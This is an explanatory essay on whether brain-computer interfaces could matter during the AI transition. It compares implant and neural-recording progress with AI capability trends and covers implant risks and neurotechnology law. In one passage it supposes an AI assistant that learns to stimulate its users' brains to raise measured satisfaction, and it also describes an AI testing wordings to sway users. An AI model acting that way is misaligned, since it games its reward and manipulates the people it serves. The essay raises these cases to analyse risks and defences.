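Brain-computer interfaces might help enforce an AI treaty. Shulman doubts that they will greatly enhance adults, but he suggests that the leaders of the United States and China could use them to prove to each other that they were telling the truth about the treaty. That would require a reliable lie detector, which does not exist, and each side would have to trust the equipment. Even a perfect detector would reveal only what a leader believed on the day of the test, so inspectors would still have to visit data centres to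 look for secret projects that the leader had not been told about.

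## Will augmentation arrive soon enough to affect the AI transition?

A technology that makes people smarter or joins them to AI can influence the AI transition only if enough people have it before AI does most of the intellectual work. In late 2026, a few dozen people have a Neuralink implant, while the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles several times a year. Either pace could change, and Vance, who has reported on Neuralink for eight years, writes in his LIFE cover story that he cannot claim to know how fast AI or brain implants will progress. But AI is advancing so much faster that implants would remain far behind for the next few years even if the estimates contained large errors.

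### Promises and participants

Neuralink put its device into three people in 2024. It had 12 participants by September 2025, 21 by late January 2026, and "30+" when it announced its pivotal trial on 25 November 2026. It added about two people a month between September and January, then between one and just under two a month through November, depending on whether "30+" meant 31 or 39. The pace therefore did not pick up in 2026 and may have slowed.

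Musk had promised much more. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says* (2026) quotes his post of 31 December 2025, in which he said that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and make surgery almost entirely automatic. He had earlier suggested that the company could have more than 1,000 patients by 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Wants To Make Neuralink Surgeries Fully Automated This 2026* (2026). At two new participants a month, reaching 1,000 would take another 40 years. That calculation is not a forecast, because regulators limit trial enrolment and Neuralink may be able to make far more implants than it is allowed to use. But even with high-volume production, few patients will receive implants until the company has permission to sell them.

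His older forecasts were also too optimistic. In 2017 he told Tim Urban that Neuralink aimed to bring a product for some severe brain injuries to market in about four years, and that people without disabilities might use the technology in eight to ten. Four years passed before the company had operated on anyone, and the eight-to-ten-year window ends in 2027.

### From a trial to a healthy customer

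Even a successful pivotal trial would not automatically give Neuralink permission to sell its implant, as Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026).

Earlier devices took a long time to get from the laboratory to the market. Cochlear implants were pioneered in the 1970s and reached patients in the 1980s, according to *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface*. French doctors began modern deep brain stimulation in 1987, and the FDA approved it for tremor in 1997 and for Parkinson's disease in 2002. The closest precedent for Neuralink may be NeuroPace's RNS, an implant in the skull that detects the start of an epileptic seizure and tries to stop it. Its pivotal trial began in 2005, and the FDA approved the device in 2013.

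None of these devices has since become an enhancement for healthy people. Cochlear implants have been on sale for about four decades, and nobody with normal hearing gets one. The trials on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with paralysis, severe speech impairment or severe vision loss. A company that wanted to sell implants to healthy people would probably need new trials, because healthy people have more to lose from brain surgery.

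The table shows how quickly this could happen if nothing went wrong. The first two durations are those given earlier for Neuralink's trial and its review. The others assume that trials with healthy volunteers would take about as long and would start as soon as the implant was on sale.

| Step | Duration | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trial in people with ALS | 24 months | Late 2028 |
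| FDA review | 12 to 18 months | Late 2029 to mid-2030 |
| Small safety trial in healthy volunteers | 1 to 2 years | Late 2030 to mid-2032 |
| Pivotal trial in healthy volunteers | 2 to 3 years | Late 2032 to mid-2035 |
| Second FDA review | 12 to 18 months | Late 2033 to late 2036 |

This schedule is optimistic because it leaves out the time to recruit participants and assumes that the implant does something a healthy person would want. A few determined people could get an implant sooner, but they would be too few to change how the AI transition goes. American doctors are allowed to use an approved device for a purpose that the FDA has not reviewed, and Phil Kennedy went to Belize for his implant.

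### Seven years per doubling

Implants sold to healthy people could also turn out to do too little. Much of the hope for better ones rests on recording from more neurons. In *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, Stevenson and Kording (2011) found that the number of neurons researchers can record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years for five decades. They fitted an exponential trend to the largest recordings in 56 studies, beginning with single electrodes in the 1950s.

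A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is about 70 years at seven years per doubling. If an implant recorded 1,000 neurons in 2026, one that recorded a million would arrive around 2096.

Stevenson and Kording's own forecast has held up much better than Musk's. They expected researchers to record roughly 1,000 neurons at once within about 15 years. Musacchio (2026), in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, finds that recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

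Most later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, although the Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* website still gives about seven years.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 years | 74 years |
| Stevenson's later update | 6 years | 60 years |
| Stevenson's re-analysis, 2021 | 4.5 to 5.6 years | 45 to 56 years |
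| *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, electrodes since 1990 | 5.2 years | 52 years |
| xcorr, rate in 2021 if progress is accelerating | 3.6 years | 36 years |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, imaging with light | 1.6 years | 16 years |

Estimates for electrodes differ partly because they use different statistical models. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) used a model that gives more weight to large recordings, most of which are recent. If progress has sped up, such a model finds a shorter doubling time than one that treats every decade equally. The post then fitted a curve in which the doubling time shrinks, which would bring recordings of a million neurons by 2045. According to the post, physical limits or a new method could move that date far in either direction.

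Imaging, in which researchers film neurons that light up when active, has advanced much faster but is of little use for human implants. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) describes a recording of a million neurons in a mouse, about a tenth of its cortex. Imaging requires a window in the skull, a thinned skull or a transparent animal such as a young zebrafish, and usually genetic modification. The light also changes more slowly than the neurons fire.

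Nearly all the record figures for electrodes come from animals too. Human devices seem to have improved at a similar pace. Kevin Warwick's nerve implant had 100 electrodes in 2002, and Noland Arbaugh's brain implant had 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six and a half years. But two devices are too few to establish a trend, and the number of electrodes is not the number of neurons recorded. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* cautions that, as methods diversified, "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things.

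### Could better hardware beat the trend?

Silicon manufacturing has already improved electrodes. A Neuropixels probe, used in nine of the ten largest electrode recordings that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* found, has hundreds or thousands of recording sites on a shank thinner than a hair. Circuits on the probe amplify and combine the signals, so each site does not need its own wire. Paradromics has borrowed manufacturing methods from camera sensors, which phone makers have spent huge sums improving. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, concerted investment could break the trend, especially for electrodes.

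Other limits do not depend on manufacturing: each shank pushes tissue aside, electronics give off heat, and software has to work out which neuron produced each spike. Even if the number of neurons recorded at once keeps doubling every 5.2 years, going from 5,000 to the human brain's 86 billion would take 24 doublings, or about 125 years. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time.

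Even a faster trend might not make implants much more capable. Stevenson and Kording tested how well models could predict when a neuron would fire. When a model treated each neuron separately, recording more neurons did not help. When it included the neurons' effects on one another, each doubling of the number recorded improved accuracy by about the same amount. At one doubling every seven years, accuracy would rise at a roughly constant rate. The researchers expected even this improvement to level off once a recording included most of the relevant cells.

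Recording more neurons reveals more about the brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* estimated that recording a thousand times as many neurons in worms, fish and mice would reveal about 30 to 540 times as many independent patterns of activity, depending on the experiment. But many of those patterns would be useless for controlling a computer. Urai and colleagues describe a study in which only 18 percent of neurons in a mouse's main visual area responded to the striped images it was shown, and others in which much of the activity reflected fidgeting. And if Zheng and Meister are right that people act at about 10 bits per second, a healthy user could not use most of the extra detail.

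### AI's doubling time is measured in months

METR measures AI progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, but using either end of that range would change the average doubling time only to 5.6 or 3.5 months.

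Other 2026 estimates of the doubling time are similar. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May) gives 4.2 months, based on the task length at which systems succeed 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June) gives roughly four months. At four months per doubling, a thousandfold rise takes a little over three years, compared with decades for neural recording. Implants are therefore likely to change little during a period in which AI may change a great deal, though the two figures measure different things and their ratio does not show how far humans would fall behind.

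AI progress may be speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. Staff using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive. Their estimate deserves some scepticism, since programmers in METR's earlier experiment believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

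Zvi concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, by simple extrapolation, AI will be able to design its own successors without human help in less than a year. Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling only much shorter tasks at those companies. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

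METR's next update partly supports him. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to the tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but systems remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff did not find any AI system useful when they designed new tests. The strongest evidence of rapid progress therefore comes from work that a computer can check. How soon AI does most intellectual work depends on whether that progress extends to work that a computer cannot check.

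Forecasts differ by more than 20 years. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because the institute asked about AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than automating AI research. The institute also says recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

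### If advanced AI arrives within five years

By the end of 2031, Neuralink's implant could have been on sale to people with ALS for about two years. At best, a pivotal trial in healthy volunteers would be under way. The number of neurons that electrodes can record would have nearly doubled. Even if Naam is right that the length of real tasks AI can do doubles only once a year, that length would have grown 32-fold.

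In this case implants could do almost nothing to keep people in control of AI. They could let some paralysed people work again, including on AI safety, as Casey Harrell's implant lets him keep a full-time job. Headsets are the only brain-computer interfaces that many healthy people could have by then, and even a good one would mostly save them time giving instructions. Researchers could also collect brain recordings for alignment experiments in time, because this needs no new hardware or mass adoption, though the data may not help.

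Musk's argument is weakest on timing. He wants billions of people to have a fast brain-computer link before superintelligence arrives, but he also expects superintelligence soon, and the sooner it arrives, the less likely it is that anyone will have such a link.

### If it arrives around 2050

If the AI transition came around 2050, there would be time for several generations of implants. The number of recorded neurons would grow about tenfold by then if it doubled every 7.4 years, and about a hundredfold if it doubled every 3.6 years. Implants that have 1,000 channels today might have 10,000 to 100,000. Healthy people could have had access to implants for 15 years, and researchers would know whether the devices improved memory or reasoning.

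Enhancement could then matter, at least among small groups such as safety researchers. Reaching most of the population would be harder. Makers of cochlear implants registered about 737,000 devices in roughly 35 years. An implant for healthy people might spread faster if it were safe and clearly useful, but it would have to reach thousands of times as many people to give billions a share of control over AI.

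The extra time would help other kinds of enhancement at least as much. The main objection to choosing embryos for intelligence was that the children would grow up too late, but a child born in 2028 would be 22 in 2050. Implants would also face strong competition from AI outside the body, which would have had the same 24 years to improve.

### If governments agree to slow down

MIRI proposes halting the development of superintelligence and enhancing people in the meantime. Under that plan, implants could contribute more if the halt lasted longer. If the number of neurons that electrodes can record doubles every 5.2 years, it would be about four times as high after ten years and 14 times as high after 20. An implant would need at least seven to ten years to complete the trials in the table above and reach healthy buyers.

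The slowdowns that AI companies have discussed are unlikely to last that long. In September, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei called for the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to The Indian Express. A pause of six months or a year could give researchers time to test a new model thoroughly, but it would be too short to complete Neuralink's present trial.

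A government that relied on enhancement would therefore need a treaty lasting many years, and would have to begin funding the trials at once. It could fund them without weakening the halt, because Harrell's decoder is tiny compared with the models such a treaty would restrict, and neuroscientists could keep using existing AI systems. The bigger difficulty is political. Each year of delay would give every country another chance to defect, while the enhanced researchers meant to justify the wait might still be years away.

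### Would AI build the implants?

All three cases assume that neurotechnology will keep advancing at roughly its past pace. Optimists reply that AI will speed it up, so brain-computer links could arrive much sooner than past trends suggest.

AI has already made some neuroscience far cheaper. To map how neurons connect, researchers slice a dead brain, photograph the slices and trace each cell from one slice to the next. The first complete map, of a worm, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues report that faster microscopes and AI tracing have brought this down to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. People still have to correct the software's mistakes, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites an estimate that correcting them for a whole mouse brain would take at least 300,000 years of human work. Better AI could remove most of that work. It could also design electrodes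 and improve decoders, as it has already improved Harrell's.

But AI helps most with data that researchers already have. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of ever larger brains to become feasible, but they expect recordings from single cells in those brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future. Someone still has to implant the electrodes and wait to see how well they work over time. The woman with ALS who used her implant at home for seven years began to have serious trouble only after six, and a faster computer would not have revealed that much sooner.

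The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how soon an implant can arrive, just as a human partner limits how fast an AI can work. Suppose a new implant takes 12 years: 8 for design, laboratory work and analysis, and 4 for following patients and regulatory review. If AI made the first part ten times as fast, the total would fall to 4.8 years. Speeding up that part further could not bring the total below 4 years unless regulators accepted shorter trials or relied on simulations of what happens in a brain over several years.

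How much this helps depends on how long the period lasts in which AI can transform neurotechnology but can't yet do most other intellectual work. If Naam is right that AI is mastering real work slowly, this period could be long enough for AI-designed implants to reach healthy people before the transition is over. If METR's trends continue and carry over to work that needs judgement, it might last only a year or two, which is shorter than a single clinical trial, and merger would come too late to shape the transition.

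A superintelligent AI might eventually solve problems that have held up neuroscientists for decades, including how to write a complex thought into a brain. Shulman's warning against letting an untrusted AI write to people's brains would then apply to any implant it designed.

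## What dangers do brain links create, and what do the laws cover?

Some dangers of brain implants have already harmed people, while others depend on devices that nobody has built. The best-documented danger is that an implant can outlast the company that made it.

### Implants without a maker

Second Sight, which made the Argus II retinal implant, stopped producing it in 2019 to focus on Orion, its implant for the visual cortex. In March 2020 the company ran short of money and laid off most of its staff. More than 350 people had received one of its retinal implants. The chip in the eye works only with its camera glasses and processor, so a user whose processor broke lost their artificial vision unless they could find a spare. One man's doctors wanted an MRI scan to rule out a brain tumour but could not get the information they needed from the company.

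Other makers have failed too. Autonomic Technologies, whose implant treated cluster headaches in more than 700 people, closed in 2019. In Australia, Rita Leggett had an experimental implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she had to have it removed, even though she and her husband had offered to remortgage their house to keep it. She had come to see the device as part of herself, as Kevin Warwick says people do, and she grieved for it.

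People in trials have little protection against losing the use of their implants. *When Brain-Computer Interfaces Fail, Human Trial Participants Have Few Options* (Webb, 2026) describes Ian Burkhart, whose implant let him move his paralysed hand by controlling electrical stimulation of his muscles. An infection forced doctors to remove it in 2021, and he lost the movement again. In the United States, a company that ends a trial has no general duty to keep the implants working. Casey Harrell faces the same risk, since he works full-time using an experimental system that no company sells.

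Regulators could require companies to set aside money for repairing and removing implants before the first operation. That would make trials more expensive, and some small companies might never start one. A cheaper rule would require a company that closes to hand over its designs and software so that someone else could maintain the implants.

### Surgery and security

The surgical record for experimental implants is fairly good. In 2023 BrainGate researchers reported on 14 people who had implants for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They counted six serious adverse events related to the device, none of which caused permanent disability. But a complication that affects one patient in ten has a 23 percent chance of not appearing in a group of 14, so rarer ones could easily have been missed.

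Deep brain stimulation, which surgeons have performed far more often, gives a better idea of the rarer risks. Roughly one or two patients in a hundred have bleeding in the brain that causes symptoms. If a million healthy people took that risk, 10,000 to 20,000 would have such a bleed. Devices that sit outside the brain tissue may be safer.

Medical implants have proven security flaws, though nobody is publicly known to have harmed a patient by exploiting them. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because someone nearby with the right equipment could have changed their settings or drained their batteries. A similar flaw in a brain implant could let an attacker read its recordings or change how it stimulates the brain.

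Since 2023, American law has required companies that apply to sell a connected medical device to show how they will find and fix such flaws. The requirement covers applications for sale, so it does not apply directly to implants in early trials. It also depends on the company still existing when someone discovers the flaw, because an abandoned implant gets no updates.

### Can an implant overhear inner speech?

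Many people silently talk to themselves, and a speech implant sits in a part of the brain that is active when they do. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this inner speech an implant can pick up. Their four participants, including Harrell, all had electrodes in the motor cortex.

The researchers first tested seven short words. When one woman with ALS imagined saying a word, a decoder identified it 73 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent when she tried to say it aloud and 14 percent expected from guessing. The patterns of brain activity for imagined words were similar to those for attempted words, but weaker.

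Three participants then imagined whole sentences the researchers had given them, and a decoder turned these into text in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14 to 33 percent of the words wrong. Two of the participants also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, and the error rate was 26 to 54 percent. All three preferred imagining the sentences to trying to speak them because it took less effort.

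Those participants were trying to be understood, but Kunz and colleagues tested whether an implant could also detect words that nobody had asked for. They showed the woman with ALS three arrows, which she had to remember and then follow with a joystick. Before she moved, activity in her speech area contained some information about each arrow, probably because she was silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". The signal disappeared when she had to remember only one arrow or a drawn shape, although her hand made similar movements. It grew stronger when the researchers told her to memorise the arrows in words.

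In another task, Harrell and a woman who had had a stroke counted coloured shapes on a screen. The researchers limited the decoder to number words, and the numbers it produced tended to rise as the participants counted. When participants thought about something, such as a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. The researchers did not publish this output because they could not tell whether it reflected the participants' thoughts.

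An implant can pick up some words that a person silently rehearses, but no one has decoded a free train of thought into intelligible sentences. Thoughts without words may never be readable from this part of the brain.

The more practical worry is an accidental leak. A decoder trained only on attempted speech still responded to inner speech, so it might display a remark that its user had decided to keep private. Kunz and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, for users who attempt speech, they trained a decoder on both attempted and inner speech and labelled the inner speech as silence. This worked because attempting to speak adds a distinct signal, which was present even in a man who could move only his eyes. They tested this remedy only on recordings.

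The other remedy, for people who use inner speech to communicate, is a password. The system ignores everything until the user imagines a phrase unlikely to come up by chance, in this case "chitty chitty bang bang". In live tests with one participant, it correctly detected whether the user had imagined the phrase 98.75 percent of the time. That matches one error in 80 attempts, so the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 93 percent.

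The password protects users from their own decoder but not from whoever controls the equipment. The electrodes record brain activity even when the system is locked, and someone with access to the recordings could run a different decoder on them. Only encryption, quick deletion of the recordings, or the law can protect users from that person.

A government would also struggle to read an unwilling prisoner's mind, because each decoder learned from sentences that the participant deliberately tried to say or imagined saying, and a prisoner could refuse or think of something else. Recordings from a person who cooperated for medical reasons are more vulnerable because the training examples already exist.

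Headsets reveal much less, but far more people could own one. In 2012 researchers showed users of a cheap gaming headset pictures of banks, faces and numbers, and looked for P300 responses to the ones the users recognised. This made their guesses about private facts, such as which bank someone used, slightly more accurate. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, examined the policies of 30 companies that sold such devices and found that 29 placed no meaningful limits on their own access to users' data. Companies that keep recordings for years could later analyse them with better decoders.

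### An AI that can write to the brain

Brain implants can change a person's behaviour, though none can insert a belief. Deep brain stimulation sometimes makes people with Parkinson's disease elated or impulsive until a doctor adjusts it. In a case published in 1986, a woman with an electrode in her brain for chronic pain found that it also gave her pleasure. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial.

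An AI system, rather than a person, could control the stimulation. Suppose a company trained an assistant to keep its users satisfied, measured satisfaction from their brain signals, and let the assistant stimulate an area that affects mood. The assistant could do harm without any hostile goal, because it might learn that stimulation earned more reward than good advice did. Users would then truthfully say they were satisfied, so asking them would not expose the problem.

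Nobody is known to have built this combination, but cruder versions of its parts exist in adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease and in robots that learn from brain signals.

The simplest defence is a read-only implant. If a device has no circuit for delivering current, no software can make it stimulate the brain. A setting that turns stimulation off is weaker, because an update or an intruder could turn it back on. Read-only implants cannot provide artificial touch or vision, so implants for those senses need fixed current limits and electrodes placed only where the sense requires them.

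Even if an implant could only read brain signals, an AI could still influence the user through a screen. If it could see the user's reactions, it might try out different wordings and keep whichever one worked. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, addressed this risk in its 2025 Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* lists measures that UNESCO recommends to governments, including bans on using neural data for manipulation in recommender systems (the software that chooses what people see online) and on using neurotechnology for marketing while people sleep.

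### Pressure to accept a device

Some mining and transport companies already monitor workers' brains with headgear that detects drowsiness, which could prevent fatal crashes. In a guide to the Recommendation, UNESCO's national commissions acknowledge such benefits but warn that a voluntary scheme can put implicit pressure on workers and lead to discrimination against those who refuse.

An implant that improved performance would put stronger pressure on workers to get one, even if no employer required it. If colleagues with implants finished a third more work, an employee could legally refuse surgery but might still lose the next promotion. No implant yet gives healthy workers such an advantage, so this danger is hypothetical. It would grow with the benefit, so a successful enhancement would require the strongest protection for people who did not want it. Soldiers and prisoners would find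 it especially hard to refuse.

### Could brain monitoring make a dictatorship permanent?

The most extreme conjecture is that brain links could make a dictatorship last forever. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested in 2008 that brain scanning might help dictators stay in power. A more detailed 2020 version starts from the fact that dictatorships often fall because of people who hide their opposition until they see a chance to act. If everyone had an implant that detected disloyal thoughts, the state could find these people before they spoke to anyone. If the implant could also stimulate the brain, the state could punish the thought or suppress the anger behind it.

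According to this argument, nuclear weapons already discourage foreign powers from overthrowing a regime. Democracies sometimes collapse, and with such implants a collapsed democracy could never recover. Over enough time, the world would fill with permanent dictatorships, even if none conquered another country.

The same argument comes with an estimate of the risk over the next hundred years, which multiplies five probabilities:

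risk = D × E × S × R × L = 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.9 percent

D is the chance that suitable implants are developed and widely adopted, E that some countries then use them to control their people, S that such rule spreads across the world, R that it reaches practically everyone, and L that it lasts indefinitely. The estimate is meant to be cautious, and a less cautious set of numbers gives 5.4 percent. For comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1 percent over the same period.

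The figure for D is the easiest to criticise because it rests on the assumption that advanced brain interfaces are easier to develop than AI that matches people at most tasks. That looks much less plausible after the progress in AI since 2020. If D were 10 percent, the total would fall to about 0.12 percent. A government is also likely to have AI that can read every message and watch every camera long before it could perform surgery on its whole population, so it may have little need for implants.

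Thought control would also be difficult in practice. Decoders have to be fitted to each brain, and people might learn to think about forbidden subjects in ways that a decoder missed. Even perfect control of citizens would not guarantee that a regime lasted, because dictators die and their successors may want something different. Giving the rulers implants too could prevent such a change, but whoever controlled those implants would then hold the real power.

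S may instead be too low, because a state could come to dominate the world by outgrowing its rivals economically, without risking a nuclear war. The technology could also stabilise free societies, for example if officers could prove that they meant their oath to the constitution. Both possibilities depend on mind reading far beyond anything Kunz and colleagues achieved. The argument gives a reason to watch for compulsory brain monitoring, but its numbers are too uncertain to rank the danger against others.

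### Building the protective devices first

Advocates of "differential neurotechnology development" want to speed up the safest kinds of neurotechnology so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. They estimated in 2022 that the world spent about $4 billion a year developing non-drug neurotechnology, and that almost none of it had this aim. They suggested open research software, shared patents and new companies to build the most beneficial devices.

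Good read-only headsets might reduce the dangers of brain links, because people content with a headset would have less reason to want an implant that can stimulate the brain. Software that decodes speech inside the device and deletes the recording might also reduce them, and it would help patients now.

It is often hard to tell in advance which technology will protect people. A dictator could test his officials with the same lie detector that might help enforce an AI treaty. Better electrodes improve both reading from the brain and writing to it. The proposal works best for features that restrict what a system's owner can do with it, such as local decoding and limits on current.

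### Who would go without?

Access to medical devices is already unequal. The Argus II cost about $150,000, excluding surgery, and even in rich countries only a minority of the adults who could benefit from a cochlear implant have one. The UNESCO guide therefore recommends that governments prioritize fair access to reliable neurotechnology, regardless of where people live or what they earn.

Enhancement could create a different kind of inequality, because some of its benefits may come at other people's expense. A hearing aid does not harm people with normal hearing, but an implant that helped candidates pass a competitive examination would push other candidates down the ranking. Subsidies would make access fairer but increase the pressure on people who did not want surgery. Limiting enhancements in competitions would avoid that pressure, as anti-doping rules do in sport, but could discourage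 uses that benefit everyone, such as medical research.

### The law in late 2026

The main measures deal mostly with data and medical safety. Only some of them touch on the enhancement of healthy people.

| Where | Measure | What it mainly covers | Enhancement of healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Constitutional amendment, 2021 | Brain activity and information from it | No specific rules |
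| UNESCO member states | Recommendation, 2025, not binding | Rights, data, work, children and consumer products | Asks states to ban pressure and set limits |
| Five US states | Laws from 2024 to 2026 | Mostly neural data held by companies | No specific rules on approval or use |
| European Union | AI Act and medical device law | Manipulation, emotion recognition and device safety | Covers some brain stimulators |
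| China | Device principles, June 2026 | Classification and naming of medical devices | Outside their subject |

Chile's amendment requires the law to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored his brain data on its servers. In 2023, in the amendment's first major test, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the company to delete the data and told the authorities to examine the product. The ruling shows that a citizen can enforce such a right against a foreign company, but the headset in this case could only read brain activity, not alter it.

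The UNESCO Recommendation has the widest scope. It took effect on 12 November 2025, according to Smedley (2025), and also covers data such as eye movements and heart rate when someone uses them to infer a mental state. It recommends that governments make neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary, let workers withdraw at any time, and prevent the use of neurotechnology for social control. Inside Privacy reports that it also recommends prohibiting direct or indirect pressure to use enhancements, and deciding which enhancements to allow, prohibit or subject to strict conditions. Member states face no penalty for ignoring it, but UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

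In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. Delaware's legislature had also passed a bill, but the governor had not signed it when Pluribus News published *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream*. The first four states mainly extended existing privacy laws. In Connecticut, companies generally may not process neural data unless doing so is reasonably necessary or the consumer expressly consents, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026). Montana has the most detailed consent rules, which cover collection, marketing, research and disclosure.

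These laws differ over what counts as neural data. According to Spivack and Victory's *Neural Data State Tracker Chart* (2025), Connecticut's definition covers only measurements of the central nervous system. Montana's also includes the peripheral nerves, so signals from Kevin Warwick's arm implant would count there but not in Connecticut. Colorado protects the data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so data that a company used to study a known customer's moods might not be covered.

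The laws also regulate data but not what an AI system does with it, Sean Pauzauskie of the Neurorights Foundation told KFF Health News. Consumer privacy laws generally exempt medical records and clinical research, which other rules cover, so they would do little to protect Harrell. Vermont's law goes further than the others. It sets out rights to freedom of thought and to protection from unauthorised neurotechnological interventions, according to DRM's *Data Privacy, Technology and AI*. Courts have yet to decide what those rights mean in practice.

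Three Democratic US senators proposed the MIND Act in September 2025. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to study neural data and recommend rules. It would not itself give people new rights over their data.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions brain interfaces as a possible means. An AI assistant that altered its user's mood through a brain link to keep them subscribed could well fall under this ban if prosecutors could prove the harm. The act also prohibits most AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, but it does not count fatigue as an emotion, so employers may still monitor drivers for tiredness.

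China's rules focus on bringing medical products to market. Qi (2026) reports in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* that the country's regulator issued principles for classifying and naming brain-computer interface devices in June 2026. The following month, the Shanghai company NeuroXess said that its implant, which rests on the surface of the brain, had qualified for a faster review. The company plans a factory that could deliver tens of thousands of sets a year. Chinese ethics guidelines from 2024 allow some research on enhancement under strict conditions, but they are not binding.

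### A healthy person who wants an implant

None of these measures is a law on enhancement. The closest is the EU's medical device law, which also applies to equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull for non-medical purposes. A company that sells a headset that electrically stimulates the brain to improve concentration must therefore show that the headset is safe. It is less clear how that provision would apply to an implant, and it does not cover headsets that only record brain activity.

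In the United States, an implant sold to improve memory would probably count as a medical device. The FDA would then weigh the benefit to the buyer against the risk. Its review is not designed to settle whether employers may favour people who have the implant or what happens to those who decline. State laws against compulsory chips may not cover memory implants, since legislators wrote them with identification chips in mind.

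The binding rules described here also do not require the maker of an enhancement to support it for the buyer's lifetime. A healthy 30-year-old might need replacement parts and security updates for 50 years. If the company failed after ten years, the buyer would have to choose between having another operation and keeping an implant that nobody maintained.
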